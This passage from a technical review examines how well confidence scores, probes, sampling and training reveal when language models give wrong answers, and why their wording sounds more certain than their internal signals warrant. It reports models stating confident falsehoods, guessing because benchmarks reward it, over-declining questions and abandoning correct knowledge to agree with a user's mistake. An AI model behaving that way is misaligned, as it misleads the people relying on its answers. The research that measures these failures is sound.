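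The result also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) point out in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that changing the temperature in effect changes the model. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so ten attempts should match and the entropy should be 0, even if another token was almost as likely.

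### Classifiers trained on activations

The detector built by Obeso and colleagues belongs to a family of classifiers called probes. To make one, researchers run a model on many questions, save its activations at a chosen layer and token, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then fit a formula that predicts the marks from the activations. A common choice is logistic regression,

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

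where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from the marked answers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. After that, scoring an answer takes almost no time and no extra samples. But only the developer, or someone running an open model, can read the activations. A probe can also fail on unfamiliar material. The one that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison did worse when its training questions came from a different source than the test questions.

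A probe may achieve a high AUROC by learning which questions are hard, rather than by finding an internal record of the truth. People can often tell which questions are hard without examining the model's internals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions from features of the prompt, such as the category of question. The probe's accuracy in predicting correct answers was at most about 3 percentage points higher, which was within the noise, and on obscure items it was 2.5 points lower. The paper contrasts this with predicting refusals. A refusal results from the network's own computation and must leave a trace there, whereas an answer's correctness also depends on the world.

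*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found similarly modest gains from adding activations to signals from the output. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. The gains were 0.004 or less on a second task, which depended on whether an identifier existed in a database. That task left little room for improvement, because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen.

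### Where in the network the signal is strongest

Liang and colleagues give a reason to expect activations to help at least a little. They distinguish four points at which someone can measure a model's uncertainty. The first is the separate updates that the network's components make as they process a token. These add up to the hidden state, a list of activations that passes from layer to layer. The hidden state determines the token probabilities, which determine how probability is spread over meanings.

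Each stage is computed from the one before, so information can be lost but not added. Two different sets of updates can have the same sum, just as 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 do, and nobody can recover them from the total. The loss matters only if the missing information was relevant to whether the answer was right.

Researchers trained classifiers to predict whether answers from small Qwen and Llama models were correct. The first classifier used only the meanings of the model's main answer and 20 sampled ones. They then added token probabilities, followed by hidden states and then component updates. The test questions came from TriviaQA (general trivia), PopQA (people and things of varying fame) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam). The table gives the AUROCs for the two models trained to follow instructions.

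| Information used | Qwen2.5-7B: TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B: TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 | 0.882 | 0.893 | 0.768 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.773 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.774 |
| + component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.775 |

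Most of the usable signal is already in the sampled text, so it is available to people without access to the model's internals. Hidden states add at most 0.036 for Qwen and much less for Llama, and splitting them into component updates adds almost nothing. However, these classifiers were trained on marked answers, and ready-made scores, including semantic entropy, did no better than the matching classifier and usually did worse. In Qwen, hidden states also helped most with confident errors, which readers most need to know about.

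### Training a model to give a confidence

Developers can also change the model to improve its confidence estimates. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they could answer a question. The predictions were good and carried over in part to new kinds of task, but they were poorly calibrated on those tasks.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B further on examples of correct answers and of correct "Yes" or "No" judgements about its own answers. Average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, and ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. After training, the search threshold also became effective, and moving it from 10% to 90% raised the share of questions that triggered a search from 1.6% to 83.5%. At 70%, the system got 95% of the possible accuracy gain from 58% of the searches.

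They argue that training on examples moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, while reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, concentrates probability on the outputs that score best. Their comparison supports only part of this. With the same data, reinforcement learning left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.809 but lowered ECE slightly, to 0.135, which they attribute to the model becoming more accurate. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the results don't show that the better confidence estimates would hold on unfamiliar questions, where Kadavath and colleagues had found problems.

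Reinforcement learning can include confidence in the reward. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes a technique that trains models to give a calibrated confidence estimate with each answer. In all these cases, the developer trains the model once, and each later estimate takes little compute.

### Whether models act on their confidence

Researchers can compute a confidence score from a model even if the score doesn't affect what the model does. In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues tested for such an effect by letting models decline to answer.

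The researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 hard factual questions, each with four options, and it chose correctly 63.7% of the time. Its raw probabilities were far too extreme, so they divided the logits by 4.1, which would turn 98% into 72% in a choice between two options. The resulting confidence had an AUROC of 0.90.

Next they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline, and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. The confidence measured in the first round predicted which questions it declined, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other predictors they tried. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or decline.

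To test whether confidence affected how often a model declined to answer, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could alter. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, and calculated the difference between the two averages. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model processed 500 other questions. Without any change, Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of these questions. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%.

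In a final experiment, the instructions specified how confident GPT-4o had to be to answer. It declined more often as the required confidence rose, but it was too cautious. When instructed to answer if it was more than 46% sure, it declined half the time at 80% confidence.

The experiment on Gemma is good evidence that something in the activations controls whether the model answers, but it is less clear that this is confidence in general. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, so pushing the activations in that direction should change how often the model declines.

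A signal can also control behaviour without being accurate. Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62, and a probe on its activations did no better, at 0.59. Going from the strongest push towards low confidence to the strongest push towards high confidence raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, but lowered accuracy on those answers only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Gemma must have got about half of the additional questions right, so declining them had not removed many more errors than correct answers.

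GPT-4o had a much better confidence signal but made limited use of it. Declining more than half the questions raised its accuracy on the rest from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its AUROC was 0.90, so it would probably have done far better by answering only the questions with the highest first-round confidence.

### What a chatbot user can obtain

An ordinary chat window shows only text. Users can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question several times and compare the answers. They cannot read activations or retrain the model, and they see information based on token probabilities only if the provider displays it. Programmers sometimes have more access. Kumaran and colleagues obtained GPT-4o's token probabilities through OpenAI's programming interface, but Xie and colleagues warn that such interfaces do not always provide them.

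Repeating the question has better evidence behind it than the other option open to everyone. Each attempt should be in a new conversation, because the earlier answer would otherwise be part of the model's input. Two more attempts are often enough to expose a guess. If the model gives a particular date 40% of the time, the chance that both new answers repeat it is 16%, compared with 81% for a date it gives 90% of the time. Disagreement between the answers is therefore a good reason to check them. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, and a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time.

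## Errors that confidence estimates miss

Most confidence scores rely on the assumption that a model is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. There is good reason to expect this when a question has only one right answer, because if a model's replies split evenly between three towns, at least two thirds of them must be wrong. But replies that agree can all be wrong too. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove a version of both points in *The Illusion of Certainty*. When there is one right answer and the replies vary widely, the model must be giving the right answer a low probability. Closely matching replies make a serious error unlikely only if the model is accurate on average.

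### The same wrong answer every time

Some wrong answers, such as misconceptions learned in training, come up in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors, in which a model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. They tested how well common methods separated these errors from correct answers to trivia and science questions, using four Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

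| Method | AUROC when wrong answers vary | AUROC when they repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The way Tan and colleagues chose the errors almost guaranteed that semantic entropy would do poorly. They kept only errors on which all the samples agreed, so the entropy was close to zero and hardly any correct answer could score lower. The other methods had a fairer test and also did worse on repeated errors, but the classifiers still did much better than chance, so some of these errors can be detected from the model's internal state.

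Across Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, errors that varied became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of bigger models' errors. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this on one set of trivia questions, where the best methods of each type had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.65 to 0.68 for the much stronger GPT-4o. None of these models is recent, but the results suggest that confidence scores can become less useful as a model becomes more accurate.

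A repeated error need not be a misconception about the subject. Some of Chauhan's questions were about the occupations of obscure people. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes gave a common answer to that type of question, such as "politician", confidently and every time.

Chauhan sorts errors by whether the wrong answer changes between attempts and whether its token probabilities are high. These two properties determine which signals can reveal the error.

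| | Wrong answer varies | Wrong answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Disagreement among samples | Neither signal |
| Low token probability | Both signals | Token probabilities |

When neither signal works, Chauhan argues, only a judge model with independent training can catch the error.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer even when it can give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model answered correctly in its main answer and in five samples. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction, in which either a child wanted help with a school project or two students were taking a hard test. Some of the answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those scored above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong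 ones.

Any threshold on an imperfect score leaves some errors above it, so those percentages alone don't show that there is a distinct kind of error. Comparing the two introductions gives better evidence. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by token probability and took all the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either introduction. Between 18% and 36% of these questions, depending on the model and question set, produced one under both. For randomly chosen errors, the overlap was only 3% to 13%.

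Instruction tuning made the problem worse. In one setting, the base version of Mistral 7B assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its errors, while the version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what chatbot users see, assigned at least 0.9 to about 20% of its errors.

Simhi and colleagues excluded questions that the model consistently got wrong, so these errors are not learned misconceptions. Because the model answers correctly without the introduction, asking the question again in plain words may expose the error, while repeating the original message may not. Presumably, neither would expose a learned misconception.

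### Questions with several right answers

A confidence score can also raise a false alarm when a question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues give the example of drugs for type 2 diabetes, where a good model's answers may vary because several drugs are suitable.

Suppose a model is asked to name one component of the fire triangle, and it answers heat, fuel and oxygen a third of the time each. The entropy of its answers is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and every answer is right. If it splits evenly between three towns when asked for a novelist's birthplace, the entropy is also 1.10 nats, but most of the answers are wrong. Users can't distinguish these cases with a score based only on how the answers are spread.

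Tomov and colleagues prove this in general. They measure a model's error by how far its distribution over answers, $p$, is from the true distribution, $p^*$:

$$\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_k p^*_k \ln \frac{p^*_k}{p_k}$$

For any distribution $p$ that a model gives over $K$ possible answers, the true distribution could be $p$ itself, which makes the error zero. The only right answer could also be the one with the lowest probability under $p$, which is at most $1/K$, so the error would be at least $\ln K$. Any score computed from $p$ is the same in both cases.

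In experiments, confidence estimates performed much worse on questions with several right answers. For Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy ranked questions by the model's error with a score of 0.91 when each question had one right answer, but 0.55 when there were several, where 0.5 is chance. The score for comparing three different models' answers fell from 0.85 to 0.51, and classifiers on activations reached at most 0.65.

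These figures probably overstate the problem for someone who only wants to avoid false answers. Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject of the question. A model that always answered "oxygen" would never say anything false, but it would have a large error by this measure because Wikipedia mentions heat and fuel about as often.

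Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that uncertainty predicts wrong answers less well when questions are ambiguous. For example, a model asked how many levels Pac-Man has might answer 256 (the total) or 21 (the number before the game stops getting harder). An error predictor using semantic entropy alone gave the model's answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong. When the researchers added an estimate of how ambiguous the question was, the figure fell to 0.0%.

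On the scale used to measure overall benefit, 0 means a score is no better than chance at choosing which answers to reject, and 1 means it is perfect. For Qwen3-14B on trivia, adding the ambiguity estimate to semantic entropy raised the result from 0.64 to 0.76. Adding the ambiguity labels themselves raised it only to 0.67, so the estimate was probably contributing something besides ambiguity. The estimate also predicted ambiguity poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.62 on the trivia questions.

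### Missing facts

Sometimes a model can't give a reliable answer because the user has left something out. Ideally, its confidence would then fall. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tried to test this in *When Confidence Fails*, using 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they added warnings that clinical details might be missing. In another, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They never removed any facts about a patient.

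The warnings barely changed the models' stated confidence. Under the strongest warning, GPT-5's average fell from 81% to 80% and GPT-4o's from 91% to 90%. Accuracy hardly changed either, because the questions contained the same facts as before, so ignoring the false warnings was arguably correct. The researchers, however, regard the small change in confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

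Removing the correct option was a harder test.

| Model | Stated confidence with all options | With the correct option removed | Chose "Insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 87% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 97% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 100% | 24% |

GPT-5's confidence fell the most, but the model still chose a wrong option about four times in five. Llama's stated confidence rose, although its token probabilities gave the chosen option 28% on average, close to the 25% expected from a random choice among four. The token probabilities therefore contained a usable signal that the stated confidence did not reflect. The test is still a little unfair, because a model could identify the right treatment even though it was missing from the list, and reasonably reject the claim that the information was insufficient.

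*MedClarify* (2026) reports that a model's diagnostic accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points when researchers hid the patient's laboratory results, by 16.6 when they hid imaging and by 7.2 when they hid symptoms.

A system can be designed so that its confidence falls when important information is missing. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) describes a tool that judges whether a patient fits a trial and separately scores whether the record contains enough information to decide. Removing irrelevant details changed this confidence score only slightly, while removing critical ones reduced it more. Training can also improve confidence estimates. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) presents a method that measures a model's confidence as the probability that it will answer rather than ask for more information. The researchers gave models many different subsets of the facts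 needed for each problem, and the method improved calibration for all four models they tested.

These results suggest that missing facts are largely a practical problem. But the model has to recognise that something is missing, and the user needs a chance to supply it. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that language models are three times less likely than people to ask for clarification.

### Long answers

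An answer with many claims can be unreliable even when each claim is very likely to be true. If 20 claims each have a 98% chance of being correct and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

If each claim in an answer has a 98% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that every claim is correct is about 67% for 20 claims and 13% for 100. Real errors are often not independent. For example, a model that confuses two people may get several facts wrong at once. Depending on how the errors overlap, the chance that all 20 claims are correct could be between 60% and 98%.

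Readers cannot work out which claims to check from a single confidence estimate for the whole answer, even an accurate one. Two answers could both have a 67% chance of being entirely correct. In one, each of the 20 claims is 98% likely to be correct. In the other, 19 claims are certain and a single citation is 67% likely to be correct. A reader of the second answer could remove all the risk by looking up that citation, while a reader of the first would have to check all 20 claims.

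Scoring each claim separately would solve this, and the detector of invented names and citations described earlier does so for one class of claims. Chauhan outlines a more general approach that divides an answer into single facts, counts how many fresh samples contain or imply each fact, and reads the token probabilities of the words that express it. A biography could then have separate scores for a popular myth and an obscure date. Chauhan did not test this and notes two unsolved problems. Facts must be matched across samples that order and word them differently, and token probabilities depend on wording.

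When errors are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false claims but also flags 15% of true ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.90 allows. In an answer with 20 claims, each 98% likely to be true, it would flag about three true claims and 0.3 false ones on average, so about nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

### Conversations

Later replies in a conversation often build on earlier ones. Suppose a chatbot says that a contract falls under French law, a claim that is 70% likely to be right, and the user then asks about the notice period. If French law applies, the chatbot's answer might be 95% likely to be correct. A confidence estimate for that answer could be 95%, but the chance that both replies are right is 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%. Sampling the answer again would not reveal the weak premise, because every sample would start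 from the same conversation.

The user can also introduce the false premise. Hu and colleagues describe models abandoning correct knowledge to agree with a user's mistake. They also warn that errors can build up when an AI agent works on a long task, since each decision affects what the agent sees next. Researchers have mostly measured confidence on single questions, so it is unclear how much worse the confidence scores become over a real conversation.

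### Unfamiliar questions

Repeated errors are also harder to catch on questions unlike those the classifier was trained on. When Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on one question set and tested them on another, the average AUROC for repeated errors fell from 0.81 to 0.75.

Chauhan found a more complete failure with 500 questions that have no knowable answer. Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash made up confident answers to about nine in ten of them. Chauhan tested whether 15 scoring methods could separate the made-up answers from the few appropriate replies, and none had an AUROC above 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Asking GPT-4o whether its own answer was true scored 0.33, so it tended to rate made-up answers higher than appropriate replies. A classifier trained on trivia using activations from Llama's last layer fell from 0.72 to 0.44 on these questions. One that used an earlier layer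 reached 0.63, so the model's activations still contained a weak signal.

Changing the prompt can make a confidence threshold useless. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) examined predictions from tables of patient data. The model's stated confidence averaged 86% without worked examples in the prompt and 94% with them. Accuracy also improved, from about 50% to about 70%, but confidence did not differ between right and wrong predictions under either prompt. A rule that accepted answers above 90% would probably have rejected nearly all of them without the examples and accepted nearly all of them with the examples.

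### What no score can reveal

Developers can reduce many of these failures by scoring claims separately, training models to detect missing facts and collecting graded answers on more topics, although they can't collect them for every question users will ask. But some repeated errors can't be identified from the model alone, even in principle.

Suppose every source in a model's training text that gives a novelist's birthplace lists it as Leeds. That could be correct, or the novelist could have been born in York and every source could have copied an early biographer's mistake. The training text would be identical in both cases, and so would the model and its activations. Any score computed from the model, whether from samples, token probabilities or a classifier, would therefore be the same for the correct answer and the incorrect one.

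Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that the usual methods only group a model's outputs or internal states by similarity, so they measure consistency and are "fundamentally blind to factual reality". They are right about what the methods measure but too pessimistic about their value. The results for errors that vary show that consistency does track the truth on many questions. Many errors are also unlike the Leeds example. The training text may mention a fact only once or contradict itself, and this can leave a trace in the model's outputs or internal states.

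Chen and colleagues exempt classifiers trained on answers marked right or wrong, because the marks add outside information. However, the marks describe groups of answers, so they might justify a score of 95% for the birthplace but can't show whether that particular answer is correct.

### Evidence from outside the model

The obvious reply is to consult something other than the model, such as a second model, a search engine or a calculator. A second model is easy to add, but it helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

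$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 2.5%, so the weaker model will miss about half of the better model's errors.

Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers to read the judgements of 15 open models from their activations. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. A second model's accuracy can therefore matter more than which family it comes from.

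Researchers have looked for shared errors without knowing the right answers by giving models pairs of opposite claims. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. But if both accept only the claim that 61 is larger, they are consistent, and this test cannot distinguish them from two models that are right. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models' written answers agreed on were false, and contradictions revealed only some of these errors. The share would probably be lower for ordinary chatbot answers, because one claim in each test pair was false.

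In a more encouraging result from Tan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Adding a second model's activations to their classifiers raised the average AUROC for repeated errors from 0.81 to 0.86. The type of question may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Two models that are both wrong about a true-or-false claim must give the same answer, but they can give different wrong answers to an open question.

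Some evidence suggests that shared errors become more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on questions both models in a pair got wrong, more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests that overlapping training data may be one cause. Forecasts are a poor test of whether models share flaws, though, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common.

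Documents and tools can provide more independent evidence. A court database could have shown Mata's lawyers that *Varghese* did not exist, regardless of the model's confidence. Chen and colleagues want developers to check individual facts against outside sources. Chauhan recommends using a search for questions that a model can't answer, or declining them, before computing any score.

A person or the system still has to decide when to search. Hu and colleagues note that overconfident models neglect tools they need. A system that searches only when confidence is low will miss the repeated errors that most need checking. Searching every time avoids that problem but uses more resources, and the model can still misread what it finds or claim more than the source does, as in the invented finding about poetry and memory.

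Outside sources can also contain the model's mistake. If the false birthplace came from a biography that other sources copied, a web search will return the copies, and only an older record, such as a birth certificate, would reveal the error. A calculator can check the arithmetic in a drug dose but not whether the formula suits the patient. No database will list an allergy that the patient hasn't mentioned to anyone.

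## Why the wording of an answer does not follow the model's confidence

In March 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67% of the time. It used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer, as Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*.

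Models often have some internal signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Wording would be an easy way to convey that signal, because every user already sees it. But the wording reflects little of the signal, and training seems to be a large part of the reason.

### Faithful expression

An answer expresses confidence faithfully if the certainty of its wording matches the model's internal confidence. If a model names Leeds as a novelist's birthplace in four attempts out of ten, "She was born in Leeds" expresses too much certainty, while "She may have been born in Leeds" is about right.

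To measure this, researchers split an answer into claims and compare two numbers for each. The first is the model's confidence, which *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) defines as the share of sampled responses that do not contradict the claim. The second is decisiveness, or how sure the claim sounds, which another model rates from 0 to 1. In the rating instructions given in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a claim that starts with "I think" gets 0.8. *MetaFaith* (2025) combines the two numbers into a score for an answer with *N* claims:

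$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\right|$$

Its example is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains two claims. Suppose the model's samples always agree with the first claim and agree with the second 60% of the time, and the judge rates the wording of the first at 1 and of the second at 0.5. The gaps between agreement and rating are then 0 and 0.1, so the score is 1 − (0 + 0.1)/2, or 0.95. Without "possibly", the second rating would rise to 1 and the score would fall to 0.80.

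That is still a high score for an answer that states a date as fact when the model is unsure of it, because the easy claim raises the average. Researchers therefore usually average the scores within bands of confidence first, and then across the bands. A model that sounds certain about everything then gets about 0.5, since it scores well where its confidence is high and badly where it is low. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, conclude from earlier work that leading models are far from faithful and usually sound confident even when unsure.

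Faithfulness compares an answer's wording with the model's confidence, whereas calibration compares that confidence with the facts. If a model has learned a biographer's mistake and always answers "Leeds" for a novelist born in York, "She was born in Leeds" is perfectly faithful but false. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes". Wording can also be calibrated but unfaithful. If a model put System A's constant 70% into words, the phrase would be calibrated, but too weak for the answers the model always repeats and too strong for its guesses.

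Yona and colleagues want developers to pursue faithfulness because it depends only on the model's internal state, while removing all errors would require a much better signal of the truth. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by declining to answer, but this also discards 52% of its correct answers, which hedging would keep available.

They also propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states confidently. This makes the problem look smaller than it is because it excludes hedged errors, and a hedge helps only if the reader notices it and acts on it.

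### Why tests reward guessing

The best-known explanation for unwarranted answers is the incentive argument of Kalai and colleagues, which has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Models cannot answer some questions reliably, such as the birthday of someone whom the training text barely mentions.
2. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mainly work this way.
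3. Under this rule, a guess can gain a point but never lose one. If its chance of being right is *p*, it earns *p* on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.
4. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models.
5. Development therefore favours models that guess.

Anyone can check the second premise, and the third is simple arithmetic. The fourth is harder to test from outside a company, but a later experiment shows how the pressure could work. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple safeguard on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. The table shows the results for questions that did not mention scoring.

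| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score if errors cost 1 point | Same score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For all four models, a developer would reject the safeguard if they looked only at accuracy but adopt it if they subtracted a point for each error.

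Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to penalise wrong answers. If an error costs *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is more than the 0 points for "I don't know" only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make guessing pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, set L/(1 + L) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is exactly 75% sure then expects 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points from answering, the same as from declining. At 80% it expects to gain 0.2 points, and at 60% to lose 0.6. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip. The 2026 version has 3.)

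Kalai and colleagues also want each question to include the penalty for a wrong answer. A model could then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, instead of applying the same level of caution to every test.

The argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but it doesn't fully explain why they sound sure. A grader that checks only for the right town would give "I think it was Leeds" the same point as "It was Leeds", so a model would gain nothing by dropping "I think". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and declined doesn't account for hedges like "I would guess".

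### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

When Kalai and colleagues told the same four models how errors would be penalized, the models declined more often as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points and found even less response. The models still answered almost everything, and their stated confidence hardly changed. The researchers then applied the rule for the models, keeping only answers whose stated confidence was above the threshold. On a very hard exam with penalties of at least 10 points, this improved the scores of all ten models listed. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost 0, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.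 None reached a positive score, presumably because their stated confidence was far too high.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models and found that they responded to the wording of the instructions rather than to the stakes. With the threshold at 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point.

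Moon also checked whether poor confidence estimates explained the models' behavior. Each model was given a proposed answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, so it only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04.

These findings are compatible with the incentive argument, since a model that was rarely penalized for errors in training may well ignore a penalty that first appears in a prompt. They also suggest that rewriting benchmark instructions will achieve little unless developers change the training too, which may not be simple. When Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two thresholds, it did not follow new ones consistently. When trained on four, it answered less often as the threshold rose but still failed a test specified in advance, mainly because its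 decisions often broke the rule it had been trained on.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a language model only continues patterns in text, cannot notice that it lacks a fact, and writes "I don't know" only when that phrase fits the pattern. In their experiments, an external program that checked claims against a structured database blocked every false answer.

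This shows that an outside check can work, but it doesn't rule out other methods. Their view is also hard to reconcile with the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues described earlier, in which altering Gemma's activations strongly changed how often it declined to answer. The objection is strongest for mistakes that leave no trace in the model, since no reward can teach a model to report a signal it doesn't have. Kalai and colleagues also accept that pretraining produces errors, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether later training can teach models to decline to answer.

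### How preference training can reward an assured tone

Developers usually train a chatbot partly on comparisons, in which people or another model choose the better of two answers to the same question. In one common method, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the judges like confident answers and don't check the facts, a confident tone earns a reward whether or not the answer is right. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes this argument about human raters.

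*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for a bias against hedged answers. It compared answers beginning "The answer is…" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". When an answer is wrong, a good reward model should prefer the hedged version, but all five preferred the direct one. Hedging a correct answer also reduced how often the models ranked it above an incorrect answer, by 22.6% on average. The researchers reduced the bias by removing the direction in the models' activations that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones.

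This is good evidence that the reward can favour assurance, though it doesn't show how much of any particular chatbot's tone comes from the reward. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) provides some evidence from a model trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Before this training, the model flagged 67.8% of its own errors when checking its work. Afterwards, two versions flagged 44.7% and 46.3%, although their accuracy had improved.

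Training can also damage the internal signal that the wording is supposed to express. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Post-training multiplied these errors by a factor of 10 to 35. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768.

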